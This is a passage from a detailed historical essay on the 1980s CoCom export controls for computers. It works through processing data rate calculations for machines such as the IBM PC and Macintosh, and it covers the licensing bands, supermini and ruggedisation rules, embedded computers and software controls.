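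Some manuals gave only a maximum and a minimum time, because a multiplication can take longer for some numbers than for others. In those cases, the official added the maximum to twice the minimum and divided by three, which put the result closer to the minimum.

Hong Kong's discount for small caches worked similarly. It assumed that the data a processor used would be in a 64-kilobyte cache every time, in a 32-kilobyte cache 95 per cent of the time, and so on down to 75 per cent for 4 kilobytes. If an operation takes 0.2 microseconds inside the cache and 1 microsecond outside it, the official time for a processor with a 4-kilobyte cache is 0.4 microseconds (0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 1). That is twice the time with a 64-kilobyte cache, so the processor's rating is half as high. Under the American rules of 1987, both versions would have had the same rating.

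### The rating of an IBM PC

The original IBM Personal Computer used Intel's 8088 microprocessor, running at 4.77 million clock cycles per second. The 8088 had no built-in floating-point addition or multiplication, so its floating-point rate was zero and its PDR equaled its fixed-point rate.

Round numbers are enough for a first estimate. If an instruction is 32 bits long, an addition takes about 20 cycles, and a multiplication takes about 140, then the average operation takes 38 cycles, or 8 microseconds. Dividing 40.8 bits by 8 microseconds gives about 5 million bits per second.

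Intel's *iAPX 88 Book* (1981) lists the exact timings. Adding a 16-bit number from memory takes 13 cycles plus the time to work out the address, which is 6 cycles when the instruction contains the address itself, for a total of 19. Multiplying by a 16-bit number from memory takes 128 to 143 cycles plus the same 6, or 134 to 149. The rule for published ranges gives (149 + 2 × 134) / 3 = 139 cycles. Both instructions are four bytes (32 bits) long in this form. The 8088 could also work on 8-bit numbers, but the rules set a minimum operand length of 16 bits.

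The numerator is 0.85 × 32 + 0.15 × 32 + 0.55 × 16 = 40.8 bits. The denominator is 0.85 × 19 + 0.15 × 139 = 37 cycles, which take 7.76 microseconds at 4.77 million cycles per second. The rating is therefore 5.26 million bits per second, close to the first estimate. Multiplications are only 15 per cent of the operations but take 56 per cent of the time. Instructions account for 78 per cent of the bits in the numerator.

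The *Import and Export (Strategic Commodities) Regulations* of 1988 set a limit of 6.5 million bits per second for one class of complete civilian computers. By this calculation, the IBM PC was about a fifth below that limit.

The choice of timings mattered a good deal because the 8088 handled 8-bit numbers much faster than 16-bit ones. An official who took "the fastest appropriate instruction" to mean the 8-bit versions, but still counted 16-bit operands, would have got 7.66 million and put the machine over the ceiling. That reading is hard to defend because it combines the size of one operation with the speed of another, but the Hong Kong text did not expressly rule it out.

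A real 8088 would not have sustained the published speed through a long run of additions, because Intel's figures assume that the processor has already fetched the instruction. The chip took four cycles to move each byte to or from memory, one byte at a time. An addition needed four bytes of instruction and two of data, so memory traffic alone took 24 cycles, compared with an official time of 19 for the whole addition. The PDR was a theoretical rate under good conditions, and nobody had to show that a program could reach it.

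### Counting the base register

The calculation for the IBM PC assumes that a 16-bit address is enough. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 bytes, but the PC's 8088 processor could use about a million, which takes 20 bits. To reach the rest, the processor combined the address in the instruction with a starting point held in a segment register, which is a form of base register. A base register is a small store inside the processor whose contents extend a short address.

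The rules covered base registers, but not clearly. If a base register extended the range of addresses an instruction could reach, the official had to add "the number of bits necessary to use the base register" to the instruction's length and include the time for the extra addition. Lawrence noted that the phrase could mean the bits that identify the register, the bits it contains, some combination of the two, or the length of the full address that results.

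Her two suggestions about the purpose of the rule lead to quite different answers. If the rule was meant to capture all the bits that a processor handles in finding an address, the official should count both the register's name and its contents. If it was meant to reflect the size of main storage, the length of the finished address would be more appropriate. For the 8088, the possible readings give these results:

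| What the official counts | Numerator (bits) | Average time (cycles) | PDR (million bits per second) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 16-bit address only | 40.8 | 37 | 5.26 |
| Plus 2 bits to identify the register | 42.8 | 37 | 5.52 |
| Full 20-bit address | 44.8 | 37 | 5.78 |
| Plus an 8-bit prefix that selects a register | 48.8 | 39 | 5.97 |
| Plus 2 bits to identify the register and its 16-bit contents | 58.8 | 37 | 7.58 |

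Only the prefix, an extra byte that tells the 8088 to use a segment register other than the usual one, increases the time. Intel lists two additional cycles for it. The highest rating is 44 per cent above the lowest and is the only one in the table that exceeds the 1988 ceiling of 6.5 million. For an IBM PC with no more than 64 kilobytes of memory, an exporter could reasonably argue that the prefix was irrelevant, because a 16-bit address could reach all of the memory.

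The Defense Department had tried to settle such questions in a draft *PDR Handbook*, which worked through six examples. One involved a processor like the 8088, in which a 16-bit address could reach only part of a memory that needed 20-bit addresses. The handbook left out the base register on the assumption that all the operands were in the same part of memory, but Lawrence found nothing in the example to justify this. In another example, the handbook counted only the bits that identified the register. In a third, it mistakenly took instruction lengths from a version of the computer with a small memory and instruction times from a version with a larger one. Exporters and fifteen governments were unlikely to apply the rule much more consistently than the Pentagon's own specialists had.

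Officials also disagreed about whether registers counted as the most immediate storage, and the handbook was inconsistent. On the 8088, an addition between two registers takes 3 cycles instead of 19, and a multiplication about 123 instead of 139. If an official used those times with the 32-bit length of instructions that address memory, the IBM PC's rating would rise to 9.27 million. It would be 5.63 million with the 16-bit length of instructions that work between registers. Lawrence pointed out that the American text never said whether the length and the time had to come from the same instruction. The handbook always took both from the same instruction, which seems the only sensible choice, but it was a draft and not part of the law.

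### Computers with several processors

For a computer with more than one processor, the rules used a total processing data rate. If the processors shared direct access to any part of main storage, the official took the highest individual rate and added 0.75 times the rate of each of the others. Four processors rated at 10 million each would total 32.5 million. If the processors did not share main storage, the official treated each as a separate computer and did not add their rates.

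The 25 per cent deduction allowed for the time that processors sharing a memory sometimes spend waiting for one another. Six specialists from NASA, American national laboratories and the National Bureau of Standards proposed using benchmarks, or timed test programs, for export decisions in *Benchmarks to Supplant Export "FPDR" Calculations* (Bailey, Brooks and colleagues, 1988). They noted that the loss from waiting could be small in practice, especially when each processor had its own cache. They also thought the deduction was arguably unfair to makers of computers with separate memories, which received no such allowance and could be very hard to program well.

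Lawrence showed that the rules could also favour separate memories, and by a much wider margin. Her example used the American limits for exports to China in October 1987, which the government had revised by the time she published. A computer could qualify with either a total rate of up to 155 million bits per second and up to 72 million bits of main storage, or a total rate of up to 100 million bits per second and up to 134.5 million bits of storage.

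She compared two machines built from the same processor, which had a rate of 88 million. One was a hypercube, a network in which each processor exchanges messages with a few neighbours. It had sixteen processors, each with 8 million bits of its own memory. The other had two processors that shared 80 million bits of memory.

| | Sixteen processors, separate memories | Two processors, shared memory |
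|---|---:|---:|
| Simple sum of the rates | 1,408 million | 176 million |
| Rate under the rules | 88 million each | 154 million |
| Total memory | 128 million bits | 80 million bits |
| Within 155 million and 72 million bits? | No | No |
| Within 100 million and 134.5 million bits? | Yes | No |

The sixteen-processor machine could therefore go to China, but the two-processor machine could not. The pair's total rate was 88 + 0.75 × 88 = 154 million, just inside the higher speed limit, but the machine had 8 million bits too much memory to qualify under that limit. Removing a tenth of its memory would have made it eligible. If the sixteen processors had shared a memory, their total rate would have been 1,078 million.

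The American rules contained a remedy, the cumulative total processing data rate, which was the sum of all the total rates in a transaction. The hypercube's cumulative rate was 1,408 million, but the limits for China did not include this measure. Where a cumulative limit applied, separate processors counted in full while processors with a shared memory got the deduction. This is the disadvantage to separate processors that Bailey and colleagues had in mind. The same design could therefore be much too easy or somewhat too hard to export, depending on which of the two totals a rule used.

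Some computers did not fit either category. Lawrence described a machine in which each processor had its own memory but could directly access the memories of all the others, though more slowly. Sixteen of these processors would have a total rate of 1,078 million if officials treated the memories as shared; otherwise, each would count as a separate computer with a rate of 88 million. She thought only a record of the rule's purpose could settle such a case.

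Hong Kong's text had an additional rule for a single central processing unit made from several microprocessors, which told the official to add their rates together in full and ignore any that only controlled the display, the keyboard or input and output. The rule could affect personal computers with a separate floating-point chip, if an official regarded that chip as a microprocessor. The Pentagon's handbook treated a main processor and its arithmetic chip as one unit, because both took their instructions from the same stream. Lawrence wanted guidance on how to rate pairs that could work at the same time and pairs that could not.

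### What the rate left out

Lawrence concluded that the definitions were "inadequate in light of the current technology" and that they gave no meaningful result for some commonly used designs. Several of the gaps concerned the kinds of computer that one might expect to matter most for export control.

The processing data rate (PDR) measured only arithmetic. It excluded comparing, sorting and moving data, as well as logical operations on individual bits. A specialised processor that could neither add nor multiply would have had a PDR of zero, however fast it was. Bailey and colleagues noted that logical operations could make up a large share of the work on vector machines.

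The calculation also ignored how well a computer handled long numbers. Many scientific calculations need more precision than a 30-bit floating-point number offers, and the large scientific machines of the time usually worked with 64-bit numbers. But the official had to use the shortest available operand, so a processor's rating did not improve if it could add 64-bit numbers as quickly as 32-bit ones. Lawrence suggested taking the highest rate over all operand lengths, which would have better measured the performance that mattered.

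The handbook did not always use the shortest length. In one of its examples, a processor supported 16-bit fixed-point numbers but converted them to 32 bits internally, and the handbook counted all 32. For a machine with 32-bit instructions, counting 32 bits instead of 16 raises the fixed-point numerator from 40.8 to 49.6 bits and the rate by more than a fifth. Lawrence thought an official could just as reasonably have counted 16.

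Array machines were even harder to rate. One control unit sends the same instruction to many simple processing elements, and each element applies it to data in its own memory. The timing rule required the instruction and an operand to be in the same immediate storage, which made no sense for a design that kept them apart. It was also unclear whether each element counted as a central processing unit. If so, the total depended on rules written for processors that ran their own programs; otherwise, the official had no obvious way to count the elements. Bailey and colleagues left array machines out of their own proposal because they thought these needed a special study, so better drafting could not easily have fixed the problem.

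Vector processors, which work through long lists of numbers, raised a related problem. Many of them used pipelining, in which a processor starts one operation before it has finished the previous one. The first result takes a while to appear and the others follow quickly, so the official had to decide how many operations to spread the initial delay over. In the handbook's main example, this depended on how many register sets the machine had. Lawrence showed that the processor could reuse the registers and keep the pipeline running, which cut the calculated time by 25 per cent and so raised the rate by a third.

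### Why officials wanted a single number

Despite these faults, the calculation had practical advantages. Officials could rate a new computer as soon as its manual was available, without borrowing the machine or writing programs for it. A British official could check an American company's figure, and vice versa, which was useful because members licensed many sales under national discretion. PDR was also an attempt to provide the kind of definition that the West German delegate had requested in 1959.

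Test programs would have measured performance more directly than PDR, but someone would have had to run them on a working machine and check that the manufacturer had not understated its performance. Bailey and colleagues suggested that independent laboratories run the tests and publish the results. They also wanted a separate limit for each type of test, because export officials often did not know what the buyer's programs did, and a single score is hard to interpret without that information. This is a strong objection to PDR, which assumed the same mix of additions and multiplications for every buyer.

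A theoretical rate was easier to defend as an estimate of what a capable adversary might achieve. An ordinary customer wants to know how a computer will perform on typical work, but an export official has reason to assume that the buyer chose the machine because it suits a particular task. The PDR rules mostly followed this approach by assuming the fastest instruction and the best location for the data, but they ignored long operands and, in some cases, the combined power of separate processors.

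In *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports*, Hoydysh warned that vague terms such as "embedded" could undermine the agreement's purpose. An official also had to decide what words such as "main storage" and "appropriate" meant before calculating the PDR, although it looked more precise because it produced a figure with decimal places.

Lawrence recommended that the government revise the definitions to suit modern designs, or at least publish interpretations explaining their purpose. She doubted that devising a better single measure would be simple. CoCom's members adopted one, composite theoretical performance, in the early 1990s.

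## The performance bands for mainframes, minicomputers and personal computers

The 1984 agreement sorted computers into six bands by processing data rate (PDR). Exporters needed no licence for the slowest machines, while a sale of the fastest required the consent of every CoCom member. In the bands between, the other members had more say over sales of faster computers.

| PDR (million bits per second) | Procedure | What other members could do | Typical machines |
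|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2, with memory up to 1.15 million bits | No licence | Nothing | Apple II, Commodore 64, Sinclair home computers |
| 2–5 | National discretion, with a routine licence | Nothing before the sale | Most 16-bit personal computers |
| 5–15 | National discretion, with closer checks on the contract and the buyer | Read monthly reports of sales | Minicomputers and the most powerful microcomputers |
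| 15–28 | National discretion after 30 days' notice to CoCom | Object, but not veto | IBM 4331 mainframe |
| 28–48 | Favourable consideration: a 30-day review with a presumption of approval | Object, with disputed effect | IBM 4341 mainframe |
| Above 48 | General exception | Veto | Larger mainframes |

Lachica reported the lowest band from the American rules of 31 December 1984, which put the agreement into entry 1565A of the US control list. American officials described the 5–15 band and the two highest bands in *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports*. The terms for the 2–5 and 15–28 bands date from late summer 1984, before the technical committee had finished its work, so some details may have changed. The boundaries probably did not change, because the American rules also used 5 and 28 million as limits for computers inside other equipment.

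The looser rules for computers below the top limit may have mattered more to exporters than the increase in the limit itself. Washington's plan for the 1976 rules required governments to refer even these exports to CoCom before licensing them. Under the new rules, a government could license computers rated up to 15 million without telling the committee in advance, and those up to 28 million after giving notice.

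Industry was not very impressed. Grossel, who managed export administration at Hewlett-Packard, thought CoCom could have set the limits higher and doubted that the agreement would make much difference to computer companies. Stephen Bryen, the head of export controls at the Pentagon, would have preferred tighter rules for small computers, but he argued that companies had at least gained certainty and predictability.

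Exporters gained less certainty than the table suggests, because a computer's PDR showed only the most lenient treatment it could receive. When a reporter asked whether computers rated at 5 to 15 million could be exported freely, William Archey of the Commerce Department called the question too broad. His officials would first ask whether the machine was ruggedised, whether it had a hard disk and what other equipment came with it. The American rules removed controls on printers, floppy disks and displays but set separate limits for hard disks. CoCom also restricted superminis, computers with large bubble memories, computers for designing or making microchips, and equipment for upgrading machines built in the Soviet bloc.

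### Personal computers

Most newspaper reports, including *Relaxed Rules for Computer Exports Spur Interest in Soviet-Bloc Markets* (Calonius and Karlin, 1984), described the rules for personal computers by the number of bits a processor handled at once. But the bands depended on speed and memory, which usually increased with the number of bits.

The Apple II was far below the first speed limit of 2 million bits per second. The official counted 40.8 bits per operation for a simple 8-bit processor, so such a machine needed an average time of 20.4 microseconds to reach the limit. The Apple's processor ran at about one million cycles per second and had no multiplication instruction. It needed a subroutine to multiply two 16-bit numbers, which took hundreds of cycles. Multiplication made up 15 per cent of the operations, so even at 300 cycles it would have added 45 microseconds to the average,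 giving a rating below 1 million bits per second.

The memory limit of 1.15 million bits is about 140 kilobytes, so a computer with 128 kilobytes fell just within it. The limit was almost twice the 0.6 million bits that had put a machine into the more serious class under Hong Kong's earlier wording.

Schrage named the Commodore 64, the Apple IIe and the Radio Shack Model 100 as computers that the American rules would free from control. The San Francisco Chronicle's *New Export Rules for Computers* (1985) also lists the Kaypro. Some American officials had wanted to control the Apple IIe only a year earlier. An administration official explained the change to Getler by saying that the allies could not impose overwhelming restraints on goods that manufacturers were producing in the millions. This argument was about availability, so it did not require anyone to show that the machines were useless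 to an army.

Two of the computers freed from export controls were portable. The Model 100 was the size of a notebook and ran on batteries, and the Kaypro had a metal case with a handle. CoCom cared about how easily soldiers could carry a computer, but it evidently did not keep computers under control just because they were portable.

IBM's PC XT remained under control, according to the San Francisco Chronicle, but that meant only that an exporter needed a licence. The XT had the same 8088 processor as the original IBM PC, at the same speed. Intel's published timings give a PDR of 5.26 million, just above the boundary between the second and third bands. An official who allowed 24 cycles for each addition, the time the 8088 needed to move the instruction and the data, would have got about 4.7 million and put the computer in the second band. The rules favoured the published timings, but an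 exporter had some reason to argue for the lower figure.

A government could license an XT on its own in either band, but the bands differed in how much it had to find out about the contract and the buyer. The XT's built-in hard disk could also complicate an application, since it was one of the features Archey mentioned.

The Macintosh is harder to classify. The original model had 128 kilobytes of memory, within the limit for free export, so presumably its speed kept it under export control. Its Motorola 68000 processor ran at 7.8 million cycles per second and worked on 32-bit numbers internally, but exchanged data with memory 16 bits at a time. An addition from memory took 16 cycles and a multiplication about 61, and the instructions were 48 bits long. With these figures, the formula gives 56.8 bits in 2.9 microseconds, or nearly 20 million bits per second.

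On speed alone, a government could therefore have licensed a Macintosh after giving CoCom 30 days' notice. This conflicts with the newspaper reports of a ban on 32-bit personal computers. CoCom may have had a separate rule for them, or officials may have used "32-bit" as shorthand for more powerful machines and reporters may have applied it to the Macintosh. Reports from around the new year are more cautiously worded. The San Francisco Chronicle named the Macintosh and the PC XT as computers that remained controlled, and Schrage wrote that the restrictions would focus on preventing diversion of the Macintosh and IBM's newer PC-AT.

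Grossel pointed out that even a computer rated below 2 million apparently needed a licence if it could work in a network. He called this a stranglehold on the cheapest personal computers and wondered whether his company would be able to export anything. Hong Kong's 1988 *Import and Export (Strategic Commodities) Regulations* support his reading, since they list computers with message switching and computers designed for wide area networks as separate entries.

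### Why superminis had their own rule

A mainframe rated between 28 and 48 million had a presumption of approval, but a supermini of similar speed did not. Kempe and Lachica reported that CoCom set speed and memory limits for minicomputers and banned sales of superminis, the most sophisticated minicomputers.

One criterion was half a gigabyte of virtual memory. Virtual memory lets a program use more memory than the computer physically contains by moving data between main memory and disk as needed. Its size depends mainly on the length of the computer's addresses. Half a gigabyte requires addresses of at least 29 bits, so the older 16-bit minicomputers had far too little address space. A VAX had 32-bit addresses, enough for about four gigabytes.

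This test could treat two computers with the same PDR differently. IBM's 4300 mainframes used 24-bit addresses and offered programs 16 megabytes of virtual memory, one thirty-second of the supermini threshold. Even the slowest VAX exceeded the threshold, because the whole family used the same address length. Pentagon officials said at their July briefing that some IBM 4300 computers were probably exportable, while the VAX-11/782 could remain on the banned list, according to *U.S. Allies to Restrict Computer-Technology Exports to Soviet Bloc*.

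The VAX-11/782 might have failed on speed as well. It joined two VAX-11/780 processors to a shared memory, so its total rating was 1.75 times that of one processor. It exceeded the 48 million limit if each processor was rated above 27.4 million. In that case, a single VAX-11/780 could pass the speed test while the VAX-11/782 failed, although the supermini rule could stop both.

American officials told Getler that superminis were valuable to the Soviet military for designing, developing and making semiconductors and for command and control. Chip designers store the positions and connections of many thousands of components, check that the layout follows the manufacturing rules, and simulate the circuit before it is made. A program with a large virtual memory can treat all of this as one set of data. On a computer with short addresses, the programmer has to divide the work into pieces and keep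 moving them in and out of memory.

A supermini in a chip laboratory posed a greater strategic risk than another office computer in an army, because it could help produce components for thousands of other machines. CoCom also restricted computers for designing or making microelectronics as a separate category. This rule was difficult to enforce after delivery, because the same general-purpose machine could run a payroll and check circuits.

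In military command and control, a computer collects reports from many units, updates a common picture of the situation and passes on orders. It needs to run complex programs quickly for several users at once. A supermini took up less space than a mainframe and was probably easier to install at a headquarters outside a large computer centre. It was therefore reasonable to treat superminis separately, though a buyer could still do much of the same work, more awkwardly, on a permitted mainframe.

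The VAX was already a particular concern. The Austrian magazine *Profil*, in a JPRS translation, described the VAX 780 as exceptionally suitable for guiding rockets. It also reported that Americans regularly visited the Elin Computer Center in Austria to check that all its VAX computers were still there. The centre was a legitimate customer in a country outside CoCom, but Washington worried that the machines might be passed on to someone else.

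### The red line at 48 million

Commerce Department officials denied that CoCom had accepted the Pentagon's "red line", an effective ban on mainframes above 48 million, but in *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports* they acknowledged "a de facto informal threshold that touches off intensified scrutiny".

The procedure supports the Commerce Department's description, because a government could still request a general exception to sell a computer above the limit. But the Pentagon's description was a good prediction for the most important customers as long as CoCom's members kept their informal agreement not to seek exceptions for the Soviet Union or Poland.

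For Hungary, Czechoslovakia or China, the two descriptions differed more. A government could request an exception for an unusual case, such as a computer for a hospital or a weather service, and the outcome depended on whether any member vetoed it. The United States had cast most of the vetoes in 1977. If the Pentagon prevailed in Washington, it could make the threshold an absolute limit without any change to CoCom's text.

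The departments probably argued over a phrase because an agreed ban would have settled future cases in advance, whereas the exceptions procedure still let the Commerce and State Departments argue for a sale each time. The Commerce Department also had to answer to exporters, who might not apply if they believed the limit was absolute.

### Whether one member could block a sale below 48 million

The American departments disagreed about the rule for computers in the band between 28 and 48 million. The Pentagon said any CoCom member could block a sale by objecting. Hoydysh of the Commerce Department said he was unsure on what grounds a member could object and whether an objection became "an automatic veto".

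Archey thought an objection would probably allege that the buyer was military. He said members lacked the veto they had over general exceptions, but that the United States would still argue that a buyer was military. In the previous year it had shown other governments that some buyers were really military, both in favourable consideration cases and in some under national discretion. CoCom's rules forbade sales to military buyers in every band, so a convincing objection should have stopped the sale even without a veto.

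A member who objected for some other reason was in a weaker position. The most sensible reading is that a member had to give a reason connected with the buyer or the use, and that the exporting government was expected to take it seriously. If any objection could block a sale, favourable consideration differed from a general exception only in its deadline and its presumption of approval. If no objection could, it is hard to see how the 28–48 band differed from the one below it, where members could object within 30 days but had no veto. In January 1985, with the rules already in force, the two American departments had not agreed on how to read them on this point.

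The uncertainty affected products such as the IBM 4341, which was in this band. A manufacturer offering one to a Czechoslovak factory needed to know whether a single sceptical government could stop the sale. Both departments expected favourable treatment if the buyer was suitable. A company could therefore plan on approval in an ordinary case but could not promise delivery.

### Ruggedised computers

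CoCom's members also wanted to control some computers that were too slow to exceed any of the higher limits. A Western official told Lewis that the criterion was now "not just computing capacity but also flexibility and transportability". The main test of this kind was whether a computer was ruggedised.

Newspapers gave different accounts of the result. Lewis reported a ban on ruggedised computers, but Kempe and Lachica wrote that governments could sell rugged personal computers to the Soviet bloc at their own discretion. Both accounts could be partly right, because the agreement had three standards of ruggedisation.

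The highest standard was MIL-SPEC, the American military specifications for equipment that has to survive conditions such as shock, vibration and extreme temperatures. It was well defined, and Commerce officials thought CoCom was unlikely to approve computers built to meet it. The other two standards concerned commercial environments. Hoydysh said they were not clearly defined and that his department was working with the Pentagon on better definitions.

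Hong Kong's 1988 *Import and Export (Strategic Commodities) Regulations* indicate roughly where the boundaries were. One clause covers computers that are tougher than they need to be for ordinary commercial or office use, even if they don't meet the stricter standard in another clause. The three standards were therefore probably for ordinary offices, harsher civilian settings such as factory floors, and military service. The Pentagon may have meant computers in the middle category when it spoke of national discretion.

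The Hong Kong clause also required that the computer's size, weight, power consumption, reliability or other characteristics allow "easy application in mobile tactical military systems". A heavy computer in a sealed cabinet for a steelworks might be rugged enough to meet the first condition but too large to meet this second one. If the 1984 text combined the tests in the same way, this would explain how CoCom could restrict battlefield computers and still free the Radio Shack Model 100, a light plastic portable that might meet the second condition but not the first.

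Clearly rugged and clearly ordinary computers were much easier to recognise than the boundary between them. Manufacturers of office equipment also tested their products for vibration and heat, and a buyer could put an ordinary computer in a padded case. The regulations set no numerical standard for the strength of a normal office computer, so two honest officials could examine the same machine and disagree.

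Bryen named portable computers from the Californian company GRiD Systems as the main examples of what the new rules restricted. GRiD's machines used bubble memory, which stores data as tiny magnetised regions in a thin film. It has no moving parts, so it can survive knocks that might damage a disk drive. The Hong Kong clause gives bubble memory as an example of a feature that makes a computer suitable for mobile military systems, and CoCom also restricted computers with more than 256K of it.

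GRiD's chairman, Samuel Wiegand, told Seib and Lachica in January 1984 that he could see why the government wanted to control such products, though he expected controlling them to be difficult. His company had more to lose than Apple or Commodore. Its computers were expensive and advanced, and largely the same features attracted business travellers and worried the Pentagon.

### Computers inside other equipment

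By 1984 many industrial machines and laboratory instruments contained a computer, and CoCom's definitions were broad enough to cover nearly all of them. In Hong Kong's 1988 *Import and Export (Strategic Commodities) Regulations*, item 1565 applied to both computers and equipment "containing electronic computers". A digital computer was any device that could accept data, store data or instructions, process the data with a stored, modifiable sequence of instructions, and produce output.

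Modification included replacing a fixed memory chip, but not rewiring the device. A machine could therefore count as a computer even if its owner never programmed it, as long as a technician could replace that chip. Without an exemption, a manufacturer might need a strategic licence for a weighing or sewing machine because of the inexpensive processor inside.

The 1984 agreement exempted two kinds of computer from licensing, according to Lachica's description of the American rules. An embedded computer, which was an integral part of a product, was exempt if its PDR was below 28 million. An incorporated computer, which a user could remove without impairing its function, was exempt only if its PDR was below 5 million. In both cases, the product containing the computer also had to be free of licensing requirements.

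The limits matched the edges of the bands. A computer rated at 20 million required a licence and 30 days' notice to CoCom if a company sold it separately, but no licence if it was embedded as an inseparable part of a packaging machine. The limit for incorporated computers was lower to guard against buyers who might order a dozen packaging machines, take out the computers and scrap the rest.

The 1988 regulations list several conditions for the embedded exemption, by which time the speed limit had risen to 43 million:

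- The computer was not the principal element of the equipment.
- No other item on the control lists described the equipment.
- The designers intended the computer for a non-strategic application, and the buyer used it for one.
- The computer's design or performance restricted it to that application.

A note beside these conditions allowed a single disk drive of up to 200 million bits, or 25 megabytes. The drive could transfer no more than 5.5 million bits per second and make no more than 40 accesses per second.

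The last condition in the list was probably the most troublesome, and it helps to explain Hoydysh's fear that the embedded exemption would be "an empty box". Manufacturers of medical scanners or machine tools rarely designed a computer from scratch, because it was cheaper to buy a standard processor board or a small minicomputer and write a program for it. The computer inside could therefore have done many other jobs, even though the finished product did only one. If officials looked at the hardware alone, few products would qualify for the exemption.

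A computer that did not meet the definition of "embedded" could still count as "incorporated", but its limit fell from 28 million to 5 million. The IBM PC's processor, rated at 5.26 million, would have exceeded the lower limit by about five per cent and missed the exemption if an instrument maker had put it on a removable board. On an integral board, the same processor would have been far below the 28 million limit, so the definition of "embedded" could matter more than any plausible disagreement about the PDR.

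The industry needed a definition based on the product as sold, not necessarily a looser speed limit. The definition could, for instance, have depended on whether a buyer could realistically use the computer for something else. But that would have required judging the cost and effort involved, and governments could differ over that too.

### What counted as programming

A related distinction was whether the user could program the computer. Hong Kong's *Import and Export (Strategic Commodities) Regulations* define user-accessible programmability as a facility for inserting, modifying or replacing programs. The definition excludes rewiring, setting controls and entering parameters.

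Setting the temperature and time on an industrial oven is clearly entering parameters, and writing a new accounting program on an office computer is clearly programming. A computer-controlled lathe is harder to classify. Typing in the length of a cut is entering a parameter, but loading a new sequence of cuts might be replacing a program. Manufacturers promoted this flexibility as an advantage, so the most modern products were the most likely to be hard to classify.

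The *Import and Export (Strategic Commodities) Regulations* separately restricted computers that let users alter the processor's microprograms, a feature called microprogrammability. Users can alter microprograms to adapt a processor to a special task, such as handling codes or signals. The regulations exempted computers on which users could only load microprograms provided by the supplier. They also allowed users to load microprograms from other sources, if these were not designed to be accessible to users and came with no training or software for altering them.

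This was one of the two new criteria that Root remembered from the compromise draft of 1983. The other was fault tolerance, and the same page of the Hong Kong text deals with ways for one processor to take over when another fails. Both therefore seem to have reached the list by 1988 at the latest. They also addressed a weakness of the PDR, which took no account of whether a computer could keep running after a failure or whether a user could redesign its instructions.

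### Fifteen interpretations of one text

American companies had complained for years that their government interpreted CoCom's rules more strictly than the allies did. The new definitions gave every government more room for interpretation. An industry official who knew the text said in *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports* that the American controls were in many ways unilateral, because the US government had interpreted the agreement on its own. He also said the technical guidelines were much stricter than the Pentagon's July briefing had suggested.

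The allies were also working out their own guidance. Channon told the UK Parliament on 31 October that his department had sent industry an open letter on 27 July, 15 days after the agreement, and had arranged several briefings. British officials would advise companies on individual cases. A new export control order and a revised booklet for exporters were due early in 1985. For some months, British companies therefore had to rely on advice from officials, which American competitors could not easily find out.

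Lawrence found ambiguities in the PDR formula, so even the ratings were open to dispute. An error of 2 million made no difference for a computer rated near 10 million, but it could matter near a boundary. A government could sell a mainframe rated at 27 million over another member's objection, but not one rated at 29 million.

The Commerce Department planned to publish notes on how it interpreted the agreement. John Boidock, who ran its Office of Export Administration, said that problems would become apparent only when companies applied for licences. The department would check on the allies through the monthly reports that each government sent to CoCom about sales under national discretion. Archey expected these reports to show fairly quickly whether other countries were interpreting the text more broadly. He said that adjusting to the agreement would take four to eight months, and that Washington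 would act if a looser interpretation put American companies at a disadvantage.

The reports were a reasonable check on the 5–15 band. If one country reported selling hundreds of minicomputers of a type that American officials would not license, those officials could ask why. But the reports arrived after the sales, and CoCom had no way to punish a member or recover the goods. The reports' value also depended on how well each government had vetted its buyers, and some European governments may have scrutinized sales under national discretion very little.

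Monthly reports were least useful for the exemptions that worried Hoydysh. If a government decided a computer was embedded, the exporter needed no licence, so there was no licensed sale to report. The same was true of a small computer that one government considered an ordinary office machine and another considered ruggedised. American officials would have to learn of such decisions from American exporters, who had good reason to complain when a foreign competitor won an order they could not accept themselves.

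## Software and manufacturing know-how

The July 1984 agreement gave software its own entry on the Industrial List, item 1566. A Pentagon source told Getler that the new controls covered the most sophisticated programs with strategic uses, such as those for networking, signal processing and real-time processing, but not over-the-counter programs. CoCom's members also widened their embargo on the know-how for making computers.

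A few kinds of program were already on the lists as accessories to other goods. Flowe (1985), in *Export Licensing of Computer Equipment and Technology*, explains that American rules treated four kinds as commodities: programs exported with a computer, and programs for machine tools, integrated circuit design and cryptography. In March 1984, after a CoCom review, the United States added programs for making or testing circuit boards and for precision measurement. With most other software, the rules treated the disk or tape as a commodity and the program on it as technical data, like a blueprint. Many people in the trade argued that some programs were neither commodities nor technical data, and so were not controlled at all.

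The American version, entry 1566A, appeared on 31 December 1984. Hong Kong's *Import and Export (Strategic Commodities) Regulations* reproduce the 1988 text, which was probably close to the original. Its definition of software matches the American one that Flowe quotes, and its speed limit for operating systems is still the 1984 figure of 48 million bits per second.

### Why programs had no speed limit

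Item 1566 described software mostly by its purpose, because a program has no processing data rate of its own and runs faster on a faster computer. A program's length is also a poor guide to its military importance, since a short code-breaking program may matter more to an army than a very long payroll program.

Operating systems, which run the computer itself, were the exception. The *Import and Export (Strategic Commodities) Regulations* restricted them according to the hardware they were designed for. The embargo covered any operating system designed for a computer with a PDR above 48 million, more than 25.2 million bits of main memory (about 3 megabytes) or more than 512 megabytes of virtual memory. Further limits applied to disks, bubble memory and tape, including a maximum of twelve tape drives, the number Washington had proposed in 1974.

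Two concessions softened this. An operating system designed for a computer within the limits stayed free of control even if it also worked on a larger one. If a manufacturer used one operating system for a whole series, a buyer could have it for the smaller models. The second concession did not help buyers of the VAX, because every VAX model exceeded the virtual memory limit.

### What item 1566 covered

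The first part of the item applied to software of every category. The *Import and Export (Strategic Commodities) Regulations* list these purposes:

- Running on a series of computers that a communist country had designed and built. Application programs were exempt if they did only routine work such as accounting, payroll, word processing or sorting data, or monitored civil pollution without working in real time.
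- Designing, developing, producing, inspecting or testing anything else under embargo.
- Performing sensitive functions from the computer item, including signal processing, image enhancement, speech and image recognition, fault tolerance, and local and wide area networks. The switching of messages and telephone calls was left to item 1567.
- Protecting classified information to a standard that a government could certify, or certifying programs that did so.

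Some of these functions were narrower than the newspaper summaries suggested. "Real-time processing", which normally means responding to an event as quickly as the event requires, was covered only when the data came from certain embargoed sensors, such as some radars, and concerned events outside the buyer's own site. The site could extend up to 1,500 metres from the centre of the computer area, so the control system of an ordinary factory would not have been covered.

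The second part of the item went through software by category:

| Category | Under embargo | Outside these clauses |
|---|---|---|
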